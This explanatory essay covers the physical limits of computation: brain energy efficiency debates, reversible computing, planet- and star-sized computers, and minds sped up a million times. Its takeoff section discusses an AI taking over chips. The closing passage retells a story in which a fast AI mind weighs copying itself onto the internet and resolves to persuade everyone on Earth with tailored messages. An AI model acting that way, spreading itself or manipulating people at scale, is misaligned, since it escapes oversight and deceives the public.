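The method that uses less energy has four positions in a row. The outer two hold the bit, and the inner two start at high energy and form the barrier. The operator slowly lowers the inner positions and raises the outer ones, so the particle drifts inwards and gives back most of the energy. This removes the barrier, which is harmless because the bit is no longer needed. The operator then slowly raises one of the inner positions to drive the particle into the other. The method used 0.81 kT, close to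 the theoretical minimum of 0.69 kT, and failed once in 10^15 attempts. It took about nine times as long as erasing a bit that had no barrier.

Cannell objected that raising and lowering a barrier means moving other particles out of stable positions, which must also take energy. DaemonicSigil replied that the barrier moves in exactly the same way whatever the bit was, so its movement holds no information to erase. A spinning wheel with electric charges fixed to its rim could move the barrier and lose very little energy. The reply seems physically correct. Landauer's method also depends on raising and lowering wells, so Cannell's objection would count against the kT ln 2 limit as well.

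Michael Frank, the reversible-computing specialist whose work both sides had cited, later joined the discussion. Cannell had quoted him as saying that any reliable irreversible device must lose about 1 electronvolt per operation, "full stop, end of story". Frank explained that in that comment he had been discussing conventional designs, which throw away the energy of each signal. He wrote that more elaborate methods can in theory get closer to the limit, but they usually take longer, and most analyses leave out the energy needed to run the controls, which can be substantial. So 1 electronvolt per operation is a reasonable estimate for the kind of machine engineers know how to build, though the laws of thermodynamics permit a smaller loss.

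### Whether wires must lose energy

Moving a bit does not erase it, so thermodynamics sets no minimum on the energy needed to move it. DaemonicSigil's example is a hard drive drifting through space, which carries its data any distance without using energy. Steven Byrnes, who has a doctorate in physics, made the same point with the Earth, whose digital data all travels around the Sun every year using almost no energy.

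Byrnes explains in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* that real chips nevertheless lose so much energy in their wires because designers take the easy option of using the same voltage for wires and transistors. A transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably at room temperature, while a wire needs only about 0.7 millivolts to carry a signal that stands out from the noise. The energy a wire loses rises with the square of the voltage, so the wires lose something like a million times more than they have to.

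Closing that gap would take a different kind of switch, or billions of microscopic voltage converters, one for each transistor's input. Byrnes thinks several such designs are sound in principle, and laboratories have built some of them, but he does not expect any in commercial chips soon. Cannell's supposed minimum is close to the losses in real chips, which Cannell took as evidence for his model. Byrnes thinks the match is a coincidence, and a less surprising one because either calculation could use only a few physical constants.

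A contestant who posts as spxtr tested the claim on a thick coaxial cable that anyone can buy. Over 100 metres, the cable turns about 0.9 watts of a 1-watt signal into heat. By Shannon's formula for the capacity of a noisy channel, it could carry 160 billion bits per second. The loss is about 0.05 femtojoules (10^-15 joules) per bit per millimetre, roughly 200 times below the 10 that Cannell had given as a lower bound. In summarising his position, Cannell accepts that some wires lose very little, but says that they are larger or slower, so neither brains nor chips use them for short connections. That may well be true of any practical chip, but it is a claim about engineering, and a better material or design could overturn it.

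### Whether a synapse needs so many ions

DaemonicSigil accepts that analog multiplication takes a lot of energy but sees no reason why a computer should multiply that way. The argument about discarded numbers implies that a digital machine could multiply two 8-bit numbers using less than 0.32 electronvolts, compared with Cannell's figure of 6,000. Cannell called this nonsense because it ignores the gates and wires that any buildable multiplier needs.

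In the prize thread, Yudkowsky offered what he called a sanity check. To pass on one pulse, a synapse releases around 10,000 molecules of neurotransmitter, which the cell later has to collect. Thousands of ions then flow through a membrane, and the cell has to pump them back out. All of these steps are irreversible. He did not see how such a process could be within a factor of a thousand of the most efficient one possible.

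Cannell replied that a synapse stores a number, multiplies by it, boosts the signal, and adjusts the stored number as the brain learns. He estimated that a digital circuit would need 10,000 to 100,000 transistors or more to do the same, each using at least 1 electronvolt per operation and about ten times that for its wiring. Yudkowsky answered that none of this explained why the job needed 10,000 molecules.

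Riedel, who had discussed the question three years earlier, would agree with Yudkowsky. He thinks it very unlikely that the brain's computing is close to Landauer's limit. The nerves that carry a signal to kick a leg use far more energy than the message requires, and some biological systems use billions of molecules to communicate about five bits. He adds that engineers have built devices close to the limit only for special experiments, and that it is reasonable to guess evolution has not solved such a hard problem.

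Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who ran the contest, had been sympathetic to Cannell's view and had given a talk on it. In *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, he gave $150 each to Byrnes, DaemonicSigil, spxtr and to Ege Erdil, who had suggested testing the claim on a real cable. He described himself as a layman and chose the winners for their new technical arguments rather than for being right. But he had become "much more skeptical" of Cannell's conclusions and thought the model of wires as tiles was probably invalid.

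Cannell conceded during the argument that he should say "limits for conventional computation" where he had often written simply of thermodynamic limits. With that qualification, much of his case holds as a description of what is hard to build, but his critics are right that the laws of physics leave far more room for improvement.

### Computing without erasing

Only reversible computers can use most of that extra room. They avoid erasing bits by keeping enough information at each step to undo it. For example, a gate can leave one bit unchanged and flip a second only if the first is 1. Applying the gate again restores both bits, so no information is lost and the Landauer limit does not apply.

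A long calculation done this way fills the memory with intermediate results, and erasing them would produce all the heat the method was meant to avoid. *Beyond Number of Bit Erasures* traces the study of such algorithms to Charles Bennett's work of 1973. Bennett proposed running the program forwards, copying the answer into blank memory, and then running the program backwards until every intermediate result has returned to zero. This leaves only the answer and the original input, and about doubles the number of steps. Later versions save memory by clearing results in stages and recalculating some of them, and Riedel estimates that large computations take two or three times as long at worst.

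The hardware is a bigger problem than the algorithms. A circuit loses less energy when it moves charge gradually, and in the usual designs the heat per operation falls roughly in proportion to the speed. A given power supply can therefore support more total computation by running many slow devices than a few fast ones, as under Woods's square-root rule. Reversible computing could thus support more digital minds on the same power, but it would do little to make a single mind think as fast as possible.

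Cannell doubts that reversible computers will be practical, mainly because of noise. An ordinary gate restores its output to a clean 0 or 1 at every step, which removes small errors before they grow. A reversible gate cannot do this, so errors build up until the machine corrects them, and correcting them releases heat, as in the ultimate laptop. How much this matters depends on the error rate, which nobody can know before building the machine.

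Frank is more hopeful but expects slow progress. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank, January 22, 2020* (2020), he said that the closest existing hardware was rudimentary, such as simple oscillators, and that the switch to reversible computing might take decades even after researchers had solved the basic problems. He said physicists knew of no fundamental limit on how little energy a reversible step could lose at a given speed, but there might be one. He estimated the field had received tens of millions of dollars over several decades, compared with trillions for conventional computing. In his later comment to DaemonicSigil, he still thought much work remained to show that any of these ideas was practical.

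There is also little urgency to develop reversible computing now. Riedel points out that ordinary chips lose thousands of kT per operation, so avoiding the last kT ln 2 would save almost nothing. Frank sees no sign that biology uses reversible computing, so the brain gives engineers no model to copy. Neurons send signals by letting ions diffuse, which loses energy at every step, whereas a reversible machine could send pulses that coast along a superconducting circuit.

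### Whether thinking needs the brain's operations

A machine might be able to think for much less energy than the brain uses, even if Cannell is right that no conventional machine could do a synapse's job for much less. A commenter in the prize thread compared the brain to a box of gas. Simulating the gas's motion might take 10^15 FLOP/s, and it might be provably impossible to do it with less computation. Nobody would conclude that the gas is performing 10^15 FLOP/s, or that it is an efficient computer.

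A comment below the *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* raises the same objection. A computer's FLOP/s rating describes what the whole machine can do, such as correctly multiplying any million pairs of numbers it is given. A count of synaptic operations is not a comparable measure of what the whole brain can compute. Each synapse could use as little energy as physics allows for its own job while the brain uses far more synapses than thinking requires. Carlsmith says his estimate also does not establish the minimum computation required.

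Cannell calls this a question about software and accepts that his argument from physics does not settle it. He has separate reasons for thinking the brain's software is good. Nervous systems have evolved for half a billion years, and distant lineages arrived at similar solutions. Engineers, partly by copying the brain, also arrived at artificial neural networks that work in a similar way. People recognise what they see in so few successive neural steps that, he argues, the brain's visual circuits must be close to the shortest that could work.

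These reasons have some force for vision, which evolution has refined for a very long time, but less for science or planning, which are recent. Another participant in the prize thread pointed out that Einstein did not use twice as many watts or neurons as an average person, yet some people produce at least a hundred times as much good science as others. If brains that use the same amount of energy differ that much, energy cannot be what limits the quality of their thought.

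A better comparison would measure what an intelligent system achieves per joule instead of how many steps it takes. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) proposes two such measures, both in bits per joule. The first is how much a system learns about the structure of its environment. The second is how much control its actions give it over what it later senses.

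Takahashi and Hayashi also derive an upper limit on learning per joule. A system cannot learn more about the world than it takes in from its data, and if it has to reuse its memory, taking in each bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat. At room temperature, this allows at most about 3.5 × 10^20 bits per joule. The limit depends on memory being reused, because a system with endless blank memory could copy facts into it reversibly and release almost no heat, but only because energy had already been used elsewhere to blank the memory. Takahashi and Hayashi therefore insist on counting that energy, and they warn that scores are comparable only between systems that face the same task under the same accounting rules.

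On this measure, a human looks far less efficient than in any row of the table. Suppose a person fills 10^15 bytes of memory with useful knowledge in thirty years, which is a generous estimate. At 20 watts, the brain uses about 2 × 10^10 joules in that time, so it learns around 400,000 bits per joule, nearly 10^15 times below the ceiling. This comparison understates the brain's efficiency, because the brain also uses that energy for seeing, moving and staying alive, and nobody knows how much computing it takes to extract a bit of real understanding from experience. Still, it shows that the brain's measured efficiency depends heavily on what one counts as its output.

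### What a brain near the limit would mean for takeoff

Cannell argues against what he calls foom, in which an AI goes from the ability of one human to that of a whole civilisation within days or hours. Such a jump needs several orders of magnitude of improvement from more computers, more efficient computers or better software. If the brain is close to the practical limits, he reasons, AI will match it only when chips are close to those limits too, leaving little room for better hardware. He thinks sudden gains in software are unlikely for the reasons above. The remaining option is for the AI to take over more chips, and in 2023 he estimated that the world had fewer than a million high-end AI chips. Running all of them for a week would take an AI from less than one to perhaps three steps beyond human level, if each step needs ten times as much computing as the last.

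This argument depends mostly on its final part, which is a count of chips in a particular year rather than a physical limit. The stock of chips grows every year. Energy efficiency matters much less, because the brain uses so little power that a machine could use far more and still be practical. Byrnes noted that an AI server using a thousand times as much power as a brain would still cost less per hour to run than his local minimum wage. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, its 20 kilowatts would cost two dollars an hour. A commenter on Cannell's first post, *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, similarly argued that even if everything in the post were true, a superintelligence could build a brain the size of a factory.

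Cannell's own figures lead to a similar conclusion. He estimated that if a human-level AI used 1 kilowatt, the world's electricity supply could run a few billion such AIs at human speed, or a few million at a thousand times that speed. When another participant asked whether millions of such minds would be "insanely transformative", he agreed.

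## Minds the size of a planet or powered by a star

A larger computer can make up for inefficient parts, but those parts are farther apart. No signal travels faster than light, so extra size eventually slows the computer down.

The best-known study of very large computers is *The physics of information processing superobjects* (1999), by the computational neuroscientist Anders Sandberg. Its subtitle, *Daily Life Among the Jupiter Brains*, uses an old nickname for a planet-sized computer. In a mailing-list message that year, Sandberg traced the nickname to Keith Henson's idea of turning the mass of Jupiter into computers that would run copies of Henson.

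### Zeus, a computer the size of a planet

Sandberg worked out one design in detail and named it Zeus. According to *How to Make a Jupiter Brain* (2021), an article about the study, Zeus is a sphere 18,000 kilometres across with 1.8 times the mass of the Earth, which gives it the density of diamond. It consists mainly of diamondoid, a diamond-like form of carbon. Its processors use quantum dots, specks of material small enough to trap single electrons, and its memory stores bits in molecules. Light carries signals between its parts. A shell around the sphere blocks radiation and holds the radiators, and fusion reactors outside the shell supply the power.

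All the processors and memory are in an outer layer about 1.35 kilometres thick, which Sandberg calls the cortex. This layer makes up less than 0.05% of the sphere's volume. Optical links fill nearly all the rest, even though Sandberg assumed only 1% of links run to distant parts of the machine.

The long links take up so much room because both their number and length increase with the size of the machine. A sphere twice as wide has eight times the volume, but eight times as many processors would need eight times as many long links, each twice as long, which would fill sixteen times the space. The larger sphere therefore has room for only about four times as many processors. Its surface is also four times as large, so a cortex of the same thickness holds as many processors as the interior can connect. Halving the share of long links would allow a cortex twice as thick, but its parts would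 be less well connected. Keeping the processors near the surface also makes them easier to cool.

Zeus could store far more minds than it could run. *Matrioshka Brains*, a set of astronomy course notes based on Sandberg's paper, gives a storage limit of 10^21 bits per cubic centimetre for diamondoid. A cortex filled with memory at that density would hold about 10^45 bits, enough for 10^29 minds of 10^15 bytes each. Heat limits how many could run at once. At room temperature, Zeus's surface would radiate about 5 × 10^17 watts, which allows 1.6 × 10^38 erasures per second at the Landauer limit. If each bit operation erases one bit and each FLOP takes 10^4 bit operations, Zeus could run about 10^19 minds at human speed, or one in ten billion of those it could store.

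Sandberg's design uses mostly reversible circuits, which could raise that number a great deal. *How to Make a Jupiter Brain* quotes Bostrom's figure of 10^42 operations per second for a planet-sized computer. Such a machine would probably need reversible circuits, or radiators much larger than its own surface, to reach that speed.

Weight also limits the size of a solid computer. By the standard formula for a uniform sphere, the pressure at the centre of Zeus would be about 1.4 million atmospheres. The course notes put the maximum size of a diamondoid body at about 10,000 kilometres, beyond which the material at the centre gives way. Sandberg later warned that a solid computer of this kind could implode, in an article carried by StatNano (2024), a nanotechnology site. The article recommends dividing the mass into a swarm of separate computers, which would also make it easier to collect sunlight.

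### Shells of computers around a star

Robert Bradbury proposed such a swarm in the late 1990s and called it a Matrioshka brain, after Russian nesting dolls. Computers orbit a star in several shells. The innermost shell runs on starlight, and each outer shell runs on waste heat from the shell inside it. A swarm around the Sun would have about 4 × 10^26 watts, enough for roughly 10^47 bit operations per second, according to *Dyson Spheres* (2020).

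Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, estimates that a shell one centimetre thick at the Earth's distance from the Sun would require about the Earth's mass in material. Light would take 17 minutes to cross the shell from one side to the other. Curtis, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop*, give a typical delay of about ten minutes for a mind built around a Sun-like star.

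Colder shells have to be much larger, because they need more surface to radiate the same power. In *Re: Matrioshka Brain detail*, a mailing-list reply to questions about the design, Bradbury (1999) wrote that superconducting computers would go in some of the outermost shells, colder than liquid nitrogen, with radiators beyond the orbits of the outer planets. Wright's formula for a shell's temperature gives a similar distance, about 26 times that from the Earth to the Sun for a shell at 77 kelvin, where nitrogen boils. A shell of that size, one centimetre thick, would need nearly 700 Earth masses of material, more than all the planets combined, and light would take seven hours to cross from one side to the other.

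It is doubtful whether the nesting achieves anything. *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist* (2016) gives the case for it, which is that a second swarm can do useful work with the first one's waste heat, and colder computers need less energy for each operation. Wright shows that this fails for computers at the Landauer limit. A single shell at temperature T, around a star with a surface temperature of T*, can compute at a rate proportional to

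1/T − 1/T*

If an inner shell is added at a higher temperature T₁, it contributes 1/T₁ − 1/T* and the outer shell contributes 1/T − 1/T₁. The total is 1/T − 1/T*, which the outer shell could achieve alone. With imperfect engines, adding the inner shell lowers the total.

Wright allows an exception for computers that use far more energy than the Landauer limit and need the same energy per operation at any temperature. Present-day chips are roughly like this. A single shell can supply such machines with at most as much useful energy as the star gives out. Five shells at temperatures from 1,000 down to 10 kelvin could supply 3.6 times as much, because each shell uses the energy before passing it on as cooler heat. But the 10-kelvin shell would be so large that light would take 19 days to cross it.

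Even without nesting, expanding a swarm gives poor returns. Once a shell captures all of the star's light, its rate of computing at the Landauer limit grows only with the fourth root of its mass, so doubling the mass adds about 20%. Doubling the rate takes sixteen times the mass and makes the shell four times as wide, so signals take four times as long to cross it. Wright concludes from energy alone that the best use of mass is generally a small, hot sphere. Signal delay is a further reason to keep the sphere small.

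### How wide a fast mind can be

A signal takes at most 2R/c to cross a sphere of radius R, where c is the speed of light. The average between two random points inside the sphere is about half that. In a later blog post, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, Sandberg argues that this delay matters only relative to the time the machine takes for one local processing step. The whole machine can act as a unit if the delay is much shorter than a step, but if it is much longer, each part takes many steps before a signal arrives from the far side.

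Signal delays in the human brain range from a few milliseconds to about 100. Sandberg takes the fastest normal firing rate as about 100 pulses per second, so one step lasts 10 milliseconds and the ratio of delay to step is between 0.1 and 10. For a microprocessor he gets about 0.3. *Matrioshka Brains* gets a ratio of 1 for the human brain, using a width of 10 centimetres, a step of one millisecond and signals at 100 metres per second. Few of the brain's fibres are that fast and few neurons fire that often, but more typical values of 10 metres per second and 10 milliseconds also give a ratio of 1.

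A mind running a million times faster than a brain needs delays a million times shorter to keep the same ratio. The brain's delays of 10 to 100 milliseconds become 10 to 100 nanoseconds. Light travels 3 to 30 metres in that time, which sets the mind's greatest width. The same calculation gives the limit at other speeds.

| Speed relative to a human | Longest delay allowed | Greatest width |
|---|---|---|
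| 1,000,000 times faster | 10 to 100 nanoseconds | 3 to 30 metres |
| 10,000 times faster | 1 to 10 microseconds | 300 metres to 3 kilometres |
| The same | 10 to 100 milliseconds | 3,000 to 30,000 kilometres |
| 10,000 times slower | 100 to 1,000 seconds | 30 million to 300 million kilometres |

Zeus, which is 18,000 kilometres across, could therefore be a single mind that thinks at about human speed. A shell at the Earth's distance from the Sun would be 300 million kilometres across and, as a single mind, would run at least 10,000 times slower than a person. A one-second human thought would take it about three hours or more.

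These widths assume that signals travel in straight lines at the speed of light. Light in glass fibre is about a third slower, and every switch adds to the delay, so real machines would have to be smaller. If each exchange has to wait for a reply, the width halves. A mind whose distant parts need to communicate less often than a brain's could be larger.

A mind sped up a million times could fill a sphere three metres across without signal delays becoming too long. That sphere has about 10,000 times the volume of a human brain, so an engineer could use parts much bulkier than neurons.

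### Heat has to leave through the surface

A dense machine may overheat before it gets too wide for its signals. The heat it produces grows with its volume, but in space it can lose heat only by radiating it from a surface. In a sphere that produces P watts per cubic metre, the total heat is (4/3)πR³P, while the surface can radiate 4πR²σT⁴, where T is its temperature and σ is a constant of nature (5.67 × 10^-8 in standard units). Setting the two equal gives the greatest radius:

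R = 3σT⁴/P

Sandberg calculates the greatest possible radius for a machine with a surface at 3,600 kelvin, above which ordinary matter made of molecules would melt. A solid block of processors that produces 100 watts per cubic centimetre could have a radius of only 29 centimetres. Quantum-dot circuits could fill a sphere with a radius of 470 metres, and a machine that produced as much heat per cubic metre as the human brain could reach two kilometres. These sizes are generous because no known computer works near that temperature. At room temperature the greatest radius is about 20,000 times smaller, so the machine that matches the brain's heat per cubic metre could reach only 10 centimetres, which is not much larger than a brain.

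The fast mind in the table faces the same problem. If it uses as much energy per step as a brain, running a million times faster raises its power from 20 watts to 20 megawatts. A sphere three metres across would have to be at about 1,900 kelvin to radiate that much, and one 30 metres across would still have to be at about 600 kelvin.

Pumping a coolant through the machine lets it use radiators much bigger than its own surface, but the pipes take up room. Sandberg estimates that in a quantum-dot computer with a radius of one kilometre, running at full speed, well under 1% of the volume could be circuitry. Pumping also uses power. Bradbury thought that even a computer of one cubic centimetre, using 100,000 watts, would use tens of per cent of its power to circulate coolant. He put the share for a planet-sized computer at more than 99.999%. Each dense computer could instead have its own large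 radiator, but the radiators would force the computers farther apart and lengthen the delays between them.

Running reversible circuits slowly helps much more, because it cuts their losses. In Sandberg's example, cutting the speed to 3% reduces the heat by a factor of 1,000. The 470-metre sphere can then grow to 470 kilometres, and although each part is slower, the whole machine does about 30 million times as much computing. But signals take 1,000 times as long to cross it, while each step takes only about 30 times as long. By Sandberg's formulas, the number of separate regions that can each stay in step internally rises by a factor of about 30,000, so the larger machine is much less like one mind.

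Sandberg concludes that a Jupiter-sized computer would be hard to build and an asteroid-sized one far easier. He expects that any planet-sized machine would either use reversible computing or consist mostly of storage, because processors "tend to be hot and small".

### One slow mind or many fast ones

Many who have thought about these delays conclude that a very large mind has to be slow or split up. In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec (1992) described how, as minds speed up, more subjective time passes while a message travels between two fixed places, so the places seem to them to move apart. For a mind sped up a million times, a message across Zeus takes about 17 subjective hours, and a message across a shell at the Earth's distance from the Sun takes 32 subjective years. Minds that wait decades for each other's messages are separate minds by any ordinary standard. Curtis and colleagues suggest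 that delay may matter more than power in determining whether a structure of this size becomes one intelligence or a loose group of smaller ones.

The alternative is to design the mind in layers. Sandberg proposes small subsystems that each stay synchronized internally and exchange results with one another on slower timescales. Curtis and colleagues describe a workshop whose participants arrived at much the same design, though they focused mainly on minds powered by the gas around giant black holes, where delays can last years. Fast controllers would run each part of the swarm, a few coordinators would manage each ring of computers, and a slow global layer would combine their results. Over time, the slow layer would set the goals of the fast ones. Curtis and colleagues suggest that a mind built this way might have no maximum size, provided its design adapts as the delays grow.

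Some kinds of computing already work roughly this way. In an evolutionary algorithm, many candidate solutions compete locally and only occasionally mix with those from elsewhere. In a mixture of experts, specialised programs each handle the problems that suit them and rarely need to exchange data with the others. Curtis and colleagues, however, think a mixture of experts is a poor choice for building a single coherent mind.

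The global layer would be slower still if it had to move much data. A radio channel one gigahertz wide carries a few billion bits per second, so sending ten terabytes takes about a day. Curtis and colleagues point out that large enough amounts of data would arrive sooner on a storage device sent along an orbit. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, their formula puts the threshold at roughly ten petabytes, and a delivery takes about a year. Faster optical links would raise that threshold.

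Both views accept the same physics and differ mainly over what counts as one mind. Layers don't increase serial speed, so a planet-sized computer has more throughput and memory than a room-sized one but is slower at any argument in which each step needs a result from the computer's far side. Human institutions are a fair precedent, since scientists produced a great deal of joint work when letters took weeks to arrive, but nobody would call the result a single mind.

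The layered design makes it hard for the slow layer to keep the fast ones working towards its goals. In a star-sized swarm, a part with a speedup of a million could go through decades of subjective time before an instruction reached it. Scientists who collaborated by letter did not face this problem, because they did not need to remain parts of one mind. Curtis and colleagues accept that building a coherent mind on this scale would require a steady purpose over tens of thousands of years. They expect the parts of a less unified swarm to behave more like an ecosystem, sometimes cooperating and sometimes competing.

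Bradbury thought the best design would depend on what the mind was thinking about. For problems that need constant communication, he suggested giving up most of the star's power and building a group of cold, superconducting planetoids. This would greatly reduce total computation but allow much more communication between the parts. He thought this might be worthwhile because the structure of the human brain suggests that communication matters more than raw computation.

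## A human mind run ten thousand to a million times faster

A planet-sized mind would think at about human speed at best, so a fast mind has to be much smaller. The usual thought experiment is a human mind run ten thousand or a million times faster but otherwise unchanged. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, discussed such minds in 1993. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2011) uses his name for them, "weak superintelligence".

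In 2008 Yudkowsky argued that a brain with the same size and software as a human's could probably run a million times faster. He assumed that the fastest neurons fire 1,000 times per second and that the fastest axons carry signals at 150 metres per second, about one two-millionth of the speed of light. He and Bostrom repeated the argument in 2011, and Bostrom later used speedups of 10,000 and a million as examples in *Superintelligence*. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares used the lower figure, basing it on transistors that already exist rather than on what physics permits.

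### The argument from switching rates

An online supplement to the book, *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, explains the reasoning. A transistor can switch at least a billion times per second. A fast neuron fires about a hundred times per second, so a transistor can switch ten million times between one spike, or pulse, and the next. Suppose a machine needs 1,000 switches in a row, each depending on the one before, to reproduce the effect of a single spike. It then does in a millionth of a second what takes the neuron a hundredth of a second, which gives a speedup of

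10^9 / (100 × 1,000) = 10,000

Yudkowsky and Soares consider 1,000 steps a generous allowance. They imagine a spike whose strength changes 999 times as it travels, and a circuit that must compute each change before starting on the next.

The speedup depends directly on these guesses. If a spike takes 100,000 steps in a row, the speedup falls to 100. If neurons fire 338 times per second, the average top rate that Wang, Ke and colleagues measured, it falls to about 3,000. The time a neuron takes to respond to its neighbours limits how fast a chain of thought can go, and even a neuron that fires only once a second can respond within milliseconds. Using the average firing rate instead, which AI Impacts' *Neuron firing rates in humans* gives as 0.1 to 2 spikes per second, would wrongly raise the speedup to between 500,000 and 10 million.

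The figure of 1,000 transistor operations counts only steps that must happen one after another. Some readers objected that a neuron does far more work than that. Its total work is greater, because it combines signals from thousands of synapses, but most of this work can happen in parallel. A circuit that adds 10,000 inputs in pairs needs only 14 rounds. An ordinary processor takes about eight clock cycles to multiply two numbers, so it can do more than a hundred multiplications in sequence in 1,000 cycles.

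The argument assumes that every part of the brain has its own circuits. If neurons had to take turns on shared circuits, each would spend most of its time waiting. The supplement's simplest example is a device in which transistors record which neurons are firing and fixed wiring determines which will fire next. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this device would probably be too crude to think as a brain does, and that it could not learn because its wiring never changes.

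They also do not claim to know how many transistors it would take to simulate a neuron's chemistry. Their thousand steps cover only passing on a spike, not computing whether the neuron fires. They would be surprised if that computation took a chain of well over a thousand steps, but they acknowledge that scientists have no agreed figure.

In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, Ege Erdil objects to inferring the speed of present AI systems from their chips, because many connections in these systems share each circuit. A commenter on the article estimated that giving each connection in the language model GPT-3.5 its own multiplying unit would take about 310,000 times as much silicon as Nvidia's H100, an AI chip released in 2022 that has the equivalent of about 560,000 such units. The resulting hardware would run one to two million times faster than a brain, if the brain takes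 one or two thousand steps per second.

By the same count, a brain with 10^14 synapses would need as much silicon as 180 million H100s. Nearly all of it would be idle at any moment, because most synapses are silent most of the time. At Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s, a brain sped up a million times needs only 10^21 FLOP/s, which is the peak output of about half a million H100s. So dedicated circuits gain serial speed by using far more silicon than the arithmetic requires, and a practical design would be a compromise.

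### The heat of a fast brain

If each step used as much energy as it does in the brain, a mind running a million times faster would need 20 megawatts. In a machine of about a litre, that is 20 kilowatts per cubic centimetre, 200 times the power density of Sandberg's solid block of processors. Twenty megawatts would turn a litre of water at body temperature into steam in an eighth of a second. Cooling the machine would take almost 100 litres of water per second, if the water warmed by 50 degrees.

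A designer could make the machine larger, since signal delays allow a mind at this speed to be at least three metres across. In a sphere that wide, 20 megawatts is only about 1.4 watts per cubic centimetre, which pumped coolant could remove.

The other remedy is to use less energy per step. Yudkowsky's 2008 argument relied on this, because he estimated that each synaptic operation uses more than a million times the Landauer limit. He and Cannell later disputed how much energy a designer could save, and the table applies the range of estimates from that dispute to a fast brain.

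| Energy per step | Power at 10,000 times human speed | Power at 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the brain | 200 kilowatts | 20 megawatts |
| 20 times less (Cannell's analog synapse) | 10 kilowatts | 1 megawatt |
| 250 times less (1 electronvolt per bit operation) | 800 watts | 80 kilowatts |
| 13,000 times less (one erasure per bit operation) | 15 watts | 1.5 kilowatts |
| 670,000 times less (only discarded numbers erased) | 0.3 watts | 30 watts |

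At 10,000 times human speed, heat is a minor obstacle in every row, since even 200 kilowatts is about what a few racks of AI servers use. At a million times, the mind could need its own substation or run off a wall socket, depending on the row. The last row is the least certain because devices near the Landauer limit have to work slowly, but they would have some time to spare. At a million times human speed, a neuron's three milliseconds between spikes become three nanoseconds, which is still three million times longer than the minimum time physics allows for a one-electronvolt switch to flip.

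Electricity for a mind running a million times faster would cost little per hour of thought. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, 20 megawatts costs $2,000 an hour. The mind would do a million hours of thinking in that time, at a fifth of a cent each, which is also what a brain's 20 watts would cost per hour at that price.

One fast mind also needs less memory than many human-speed minds doing the same amount of thinking. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains economist Robin Hanson's reasoning that a brain emulation running twice as fast needs about twice the computing power but the same amount of memory. At 10^15 bytes per mind, a million people at human speed need 10^21 bytes, while one mind running a million times faster needs only 10^15. But its memory has to respond a million times faster, and its parts have to exchange data a million times faster too. Cannell put the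 traffic between regions of the brain at around 100 gigabits per second, which would become 100 petabits per second. He thought optical links on chips might eventually carry it, in a machine that used a megawatt and cost millions of dollars.

Gwern, in *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, also expects heat to determine how fast emulations run. Ordinary processors could already run faster with better cooling. Keith Henson, who had the idea behind the Jupiter brain, argued that data centres full of emulations would eventually move to the deep sea to keep cool.

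### The outside world in slow motion

A subjective year passes in 53 minutes at a speedup of 10,000 and in about 31 seconds at a speedup of a million. Everyday events seem to the mind to last longer by the same factor.

| On the outside clock | Subjective time at 10,000 | Subjective time at 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A network delay of a tenth of a second | 17 minutes | 28 hours |
| One second | 2.8 hours | 12 days |
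| A spoken sentence of five seconds | 14 hours | 58 days |
| A one-hour experiment | 14 months | 114 years |
| One day | 27 years | 2,700 years |

Bostrom's examples, which Milan quotes, follow from the same arithmetic. At 10,000 times human speed, an emulation could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. Bostrom also imagines an emulation at the slower speed watching a friend's dropped teacup fall towards the carpet for several hours, with time to order a replacement, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap. This is slightly exaggerated, since a cup takes about 0.45 seconds to fall a metre, which the emulation would experience as 75 minutes.

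Moravec's point that places seem to move apart as minds speed up also applies on Earth. At a speedup of a million, light travels 300 metres in a subjective second, a little less than sound travels in an ordinary second. The tenth of a second in the table is roughly how long a signal in glass fibre takes to reach the other side of the Earth. Distant communities of fast minds would therefore have little contact, and their cultures might diverge, as Cannell suggests in *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence*. A commenter on the post imagined an extreme case, with a separate culture on each of the Earth's 126 billion acres.

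The amount of data such a mind exchanges with the world is less of a problem than the very long wait for anyone to answer. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) estimates that human thought and behaviour run at only about 10 bits per second. For example, in blindfolded Rubik's cube solving, players study the cube before putting on the blindfold, and a recent record-holder did this in about 5.5 seconds. The cube has 4.3 × 10^19 arrangements, or 65 bits, so the player took in about 12 bits per second. A mind running a million times faster would need about 10 megabits per second, which a home internet connection can carry.

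### Isolation and slow tools

Years before his dispute with Yudkowsky, Cannell wrote a story about waking up as such a mind. In it, engineers have built a copy of the brain's circuits from memristors, electronic parts that can store a connection strength much as a synapse does. The mind grows up in a simulated world, then learns that it runs a million times faster than the world outside.

The first problem for a mind sped up a million times is that its computers have not sped up with it. A gigahertz machine completes only 1,000 cycles per subjective second, about the pace of the electronic computers of the 1940s. Compiling a simple program takes a subjective year. No graphics chip can draw 60 million frames per second, so the mind has no visual surroundings and must use a slow text terminal. Adding chips would not help, because if each frame takes a hundredth of a second to draw, it arrives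 nearly three subjective hours late. At a speedup of 10,000, a three-gigahertz computer would seem about half as fast as the first microprocessors of the early 1970s, and the same program would compile in three or four subjective days.

Cannell concluded that engineering would be a poor use of such a mind's time. Copying itself onto the internet would also gain it little, since thousands of graphics chips would run only one more copy at ordinary human speed. A gigabit connection would still supply 1,000 bits per subjective second, or about twenty words of plain text, which is faster than anyone reads. Writing one book per subjective year, the mind would finish one every thirty seconds, or a million in a calendar year. Cannell thought its best strategy would be to persuade people by writing a message for each person on Earth.

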